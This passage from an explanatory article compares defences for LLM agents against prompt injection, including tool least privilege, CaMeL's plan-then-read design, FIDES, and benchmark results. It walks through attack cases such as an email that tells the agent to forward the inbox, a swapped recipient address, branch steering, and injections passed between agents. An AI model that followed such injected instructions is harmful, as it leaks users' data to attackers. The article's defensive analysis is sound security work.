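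OpenAI covers part of this gap by having Codex always ask for approval when an MCP tool's annotations mark it as destructive, even if other annotations mark it as read-only. This is a sensible way to use labels from an untrusted server, because they can add an approval prompt but can't remove one. A dishonest server can still leave the destructive label off.

### Removing tools the agent doesn't need

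*Least privilege* means giving a program only the permissions it needs for its task. An agent that summarises email needs a tool for reading messages but not one for sending them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports that Microsoft recommends enabling only the tools each agent needs and requiring human approval for high-impact actions.

To restrict tools without relying on the model's judgement, an administrator has to know what each tool can do. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) presents a program that examines servers in two ways. The static check searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns that suggest abilities such as running commands or writing files. The dynamic check runs the server in an isolated container, sends its tools hostile test inputs,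 and records which files, programs and network connections it uses.

The researchers tried the static check on 491 samples from MCPTox, the tool poisoning benchmark. It flagged 367 of them (74.7%), most often for writing files. The samples came from a collection of deliberate attacks, so this result doesn't show how many MCP servers have excessive permissions. The risk scores were oddly low, with 92.3% of the samples rated low risk and none rated high.

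Huang and colleagues then ran both checks on nine servers that another project had deliberately made vulnerable. The static check, which can't yet analyse JavaScript, found problems in both Python servers and in none of the seven JavaScript servers. The dynamic check flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers scored the same, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws ranged from a misleading name to outdated packages. The check may have been reacting to something these servers have in common rather than to their flaws. The test also included no harmless servers for comparison.

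A more fundamental limitation is that the program detects what a tool can do but not whether the tool's task requires it, so it can't determine which privileges are excessive. For example, the ability to write files is normal for a file server but suspicious for a weather server. The program is useful for listing what tools can do, but a person still has to decide which abilities to remove.

Limits can also depend on a call's arguments. For example, a finance agent might be allowed to pay only approved suppliers. One system, *Progent*, enforces such limits outside the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared it with a newer system on the AgentDojo benchmark. No attacks succeeded against either, and under attack both completed about 59% of the banking tasks and 87% to 89% of the office tasks. However, Progent's rules were written by hand, and the newer system's score assumes that a person approves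 some of the blocked actions.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

Least privilege doesn't help much if the user's task requires both reading strangers' text and sending messages. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes 11 researchers who propose designs that "constrain the actions of agents to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks." Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from the same year, applies this idea by having the agent choose its actions before it reads anything a stranger could have written.

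CaMeL builds on a pattern that Willison had proposed in 2023, with two separate models. The *privileged model* plans the task but never sees untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads untrusted text but can't call tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, CaMeL adds labels and an interpreter that enforces rules about them:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This program is the plan.
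2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their labels against a policy for that tool, and allows or denies the call.

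The rule can be written with two functions. Let *S(v)* be the set of sources of a value *v*, and *R(v)* the set of people who may read it. If the plan computes *v* from the values $u_1, \dots, u_k$, then

$$S(v)=S(u_1)\cup\dots\cup S(u_k), \qquad R(v)=R(u_1)\cap\dots\cap R(u_k)$$

A value therefore inherits every source of its ingredients, and only someone who may read all of the ingredients may read the result. With *T* as the set of trusted sources, a reasonable policy for sending mail is

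$$\text{allow send}(to, body) \iff S(to)\subseteq T \;\text{ and }\; to\in R(body)$$

The recipient must come from a trusted source and have permission to read the message. The interpreter also processes only calls already in the plan.

### A reminder for Bob

In Willison's example, the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. A simplified plan looks like this:

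```python
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow.")
```

The text of the reminder is trusted because it comes from the user's request. Anyone could have sent the email, so it is untrusted, and `address` inherits that label.

An attacker might send an email with an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only return a value for `address`. The plan has no step for forwarding the inbox, and the email cannot add one.

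The attacker might also give their own address as Bob's. The plan would then run as written, but with the wrong recipient. The DeepMind researchers found this weakness in Willison's original pattern. CaMeL catches it in the last line of the plan because the recipient comes from an untrusted source. The interpreter then denies the call, or the host asks the user whether to allow it.

Bob's real address would get the same treatment if it came from the email. CaMeL tracks where an address came from but can't determine whether it is the right one. The user can avoid the interruption by listing Bob as a trusted contact, but someone has to write and maintain such policies. Willison quotes the DeepMind researchers' own warning that this is a burden and that users may tire of approving exceptions.

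### Results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark measures both security and usefulness. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and plants prompt injections in the results of the agent's tools. The DeepMind researchers wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later tests support this claim for security, but not for the number of tasks completed when CaMeL's security policies are on.

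In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. Some attack runs didn't finish, so the table counts only the completed ones.

| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
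| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The fixed plan provided most of the protection in this test. Without policies, only five of 622 attacks succeeded. Adding the policies blocked every attack but caused nearly half of the tasks to fail.

This result may make the policies seem less worthwhile than they are, because a fixed plan easily defeats many of the benchmark's attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that an ordinary plan for the task wouldn't contain. In the other 47, the plan could already contain a suitable call, as in the example with Bob's address, and the attacker only has to change a value. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on attacks of this second kind.

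The loss also occurs outside banking. Garby and colleagues cite a test by the developers of TypeGuard, a system with comparable policies, on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks. TypeGuard completed 15 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

Tasks fail under CaMeL for two main reasons. First, a strict policy forbids some tasks because they require the agent to act on untrusted data, such as paying a bill whose account number is in a file. Second, the privileged model has to write the whole plan without seeing any results, so it must know the format of each tool's reply beforehand. A normal agent can work out the format from the reply itself. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the format to every tool description.

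Better models reduce the second problem. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL without policies reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

### What gets past the plan

The guarantee depends on the plan being trustworthy. The privileged model reads the tool descriptions before it plans, so a poisoned description can still influence the plan. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe ACE, a system that avoids this by working out the required tools from the user's request alone and matching them to installed tools afterwards. The matching sometimes fails, which causes the task to fail too.

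*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists trust in the user's first prompt as a gap. In the Windsurf attack, the victim copied a prompt from the attacker's website, and CaMeL would have treated that prompt as the user's own request.

Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a legitimate plan runs. If the plan is to accept an invitation when the calendar is free and decline it otherwise, an attacker who controls the calendar entry can determine the answer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this *branch steering*. In one banking task, Garby and colleagues asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could trigger any of them.

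The labels can be wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter changed a variable's label only when it executed an assignment, so a program can reveal a secret by skipping an assignment, and the label won't change. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text could make the result trusted. These are bugs rather than flaws in the idea, but they are hard to find, and CaMeL has no mathematical proof ruling them out.

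Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database entry contained an injection. The first two agents treated the entry as data, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions for the third. The third agent's privileged model treated these instructions as a request from its user and added an email to the attacker. An MCP server that uses its own agent could have the same problem.

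One fix is to send instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planner sees only variable names. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix.

No label can show whether a document is truthful. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever amount is on an invoice, a false invoice can cause a wrong payment without containing a hidden instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a standard that allows for this limit by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. Since the reference agent would presumably pay the false invoice too, the payment doesn't count as a failure of the defence against prompt injection, though the user still loses the money.

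### Successors and a first deployment

Several 2026 systems try to recover some of the tasks lost to these defences. One of them, Garby and colleagues' agent Randori, can mark specific untrusted values as acceptable, but only while it writes the plan, before it has seen any real data. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay whatever a file requested.

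*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent keep planning as it works. The system replaces sensitive data with reference numbers and short summaries, and a separate program carries out only the exact request that the policy approved. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches what was approved. In the paper's tests on AgentDojo, 0.64% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 60.8% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 70.1% without a defence.

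Others give priority to stricter checks:

- Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT examines all possible paths through a plan before the first tool call. For the reminder to Bob, the rule would be that on every path, each call to `send_email` has a trusted recipient. If the plan breaks the rule, the model can repair it before anything has happened.
- Girrens and Wang's SPA keeps labels on data that an agent stores between requests. Otherwise an attacker's account number from Monday's invoice could reappear on Tuesday as trusted memory. No attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo, but its label checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%.

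*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes FIDES, a system that labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the model plan again after each tool result, so it also labels the model's context. Once the model has read a stranger's email, FIDES treats the context as untrusted and can block tools that require a trusted context.

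Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's kit for building agents. Microsoft says the same checks work for both local tools and remote MCP servers. Developers of new hosts can use these checks, but they don't protect people who use a finished product such as Cursor unless its developer builds something similar.

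### One hostile document, six defences

A short attack makes the differences easier to see. The user asks an agent to summarise a shared document. The agent has tools for reading files and sending email, and the document contains text meant to make it email a private file to the attacker. The attack has four steps:

1. The agent reads the document.
2. The model writes a call to read the private file.
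3. The model writes a call to email the file to the attacker.
4. The mail server sends the message.

| Defence | Where the attack stops | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Before step 2 or 4 | The user notices something wrong and refuses |
| Injection filter | After step 1, or before step 2 or 4 | The filter recognises the text or the call, and the model heeds any warning |
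| Sandbox for commands | It doesn't | The agent uses permitted tools, not commands |
| Least privilege | Step 3 | The agent has no tool for sending messages |
| CaMeL | Step 2 | The plan for a summary contains neither of the attacker's calls |
| FIDES | Before step 4 | The policy for sending mail requires a trusted context |

The result changes if the user asks the agent to email the summary to the address given in the document. The administrator can't remove the mail tool because the agent needs it, and CaMeL's plan includes a call to send the summary. The attacker still can't add the private file, but the policy stops the call before step 4 because the recipient's address comes from the document.

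If the host then asks the user, the decision again depends on an approval prompt. This prompt can be more useful than an ordinary one because the labels let the host show the user that the address came from the document, but the user still has to know whether the address is correct.
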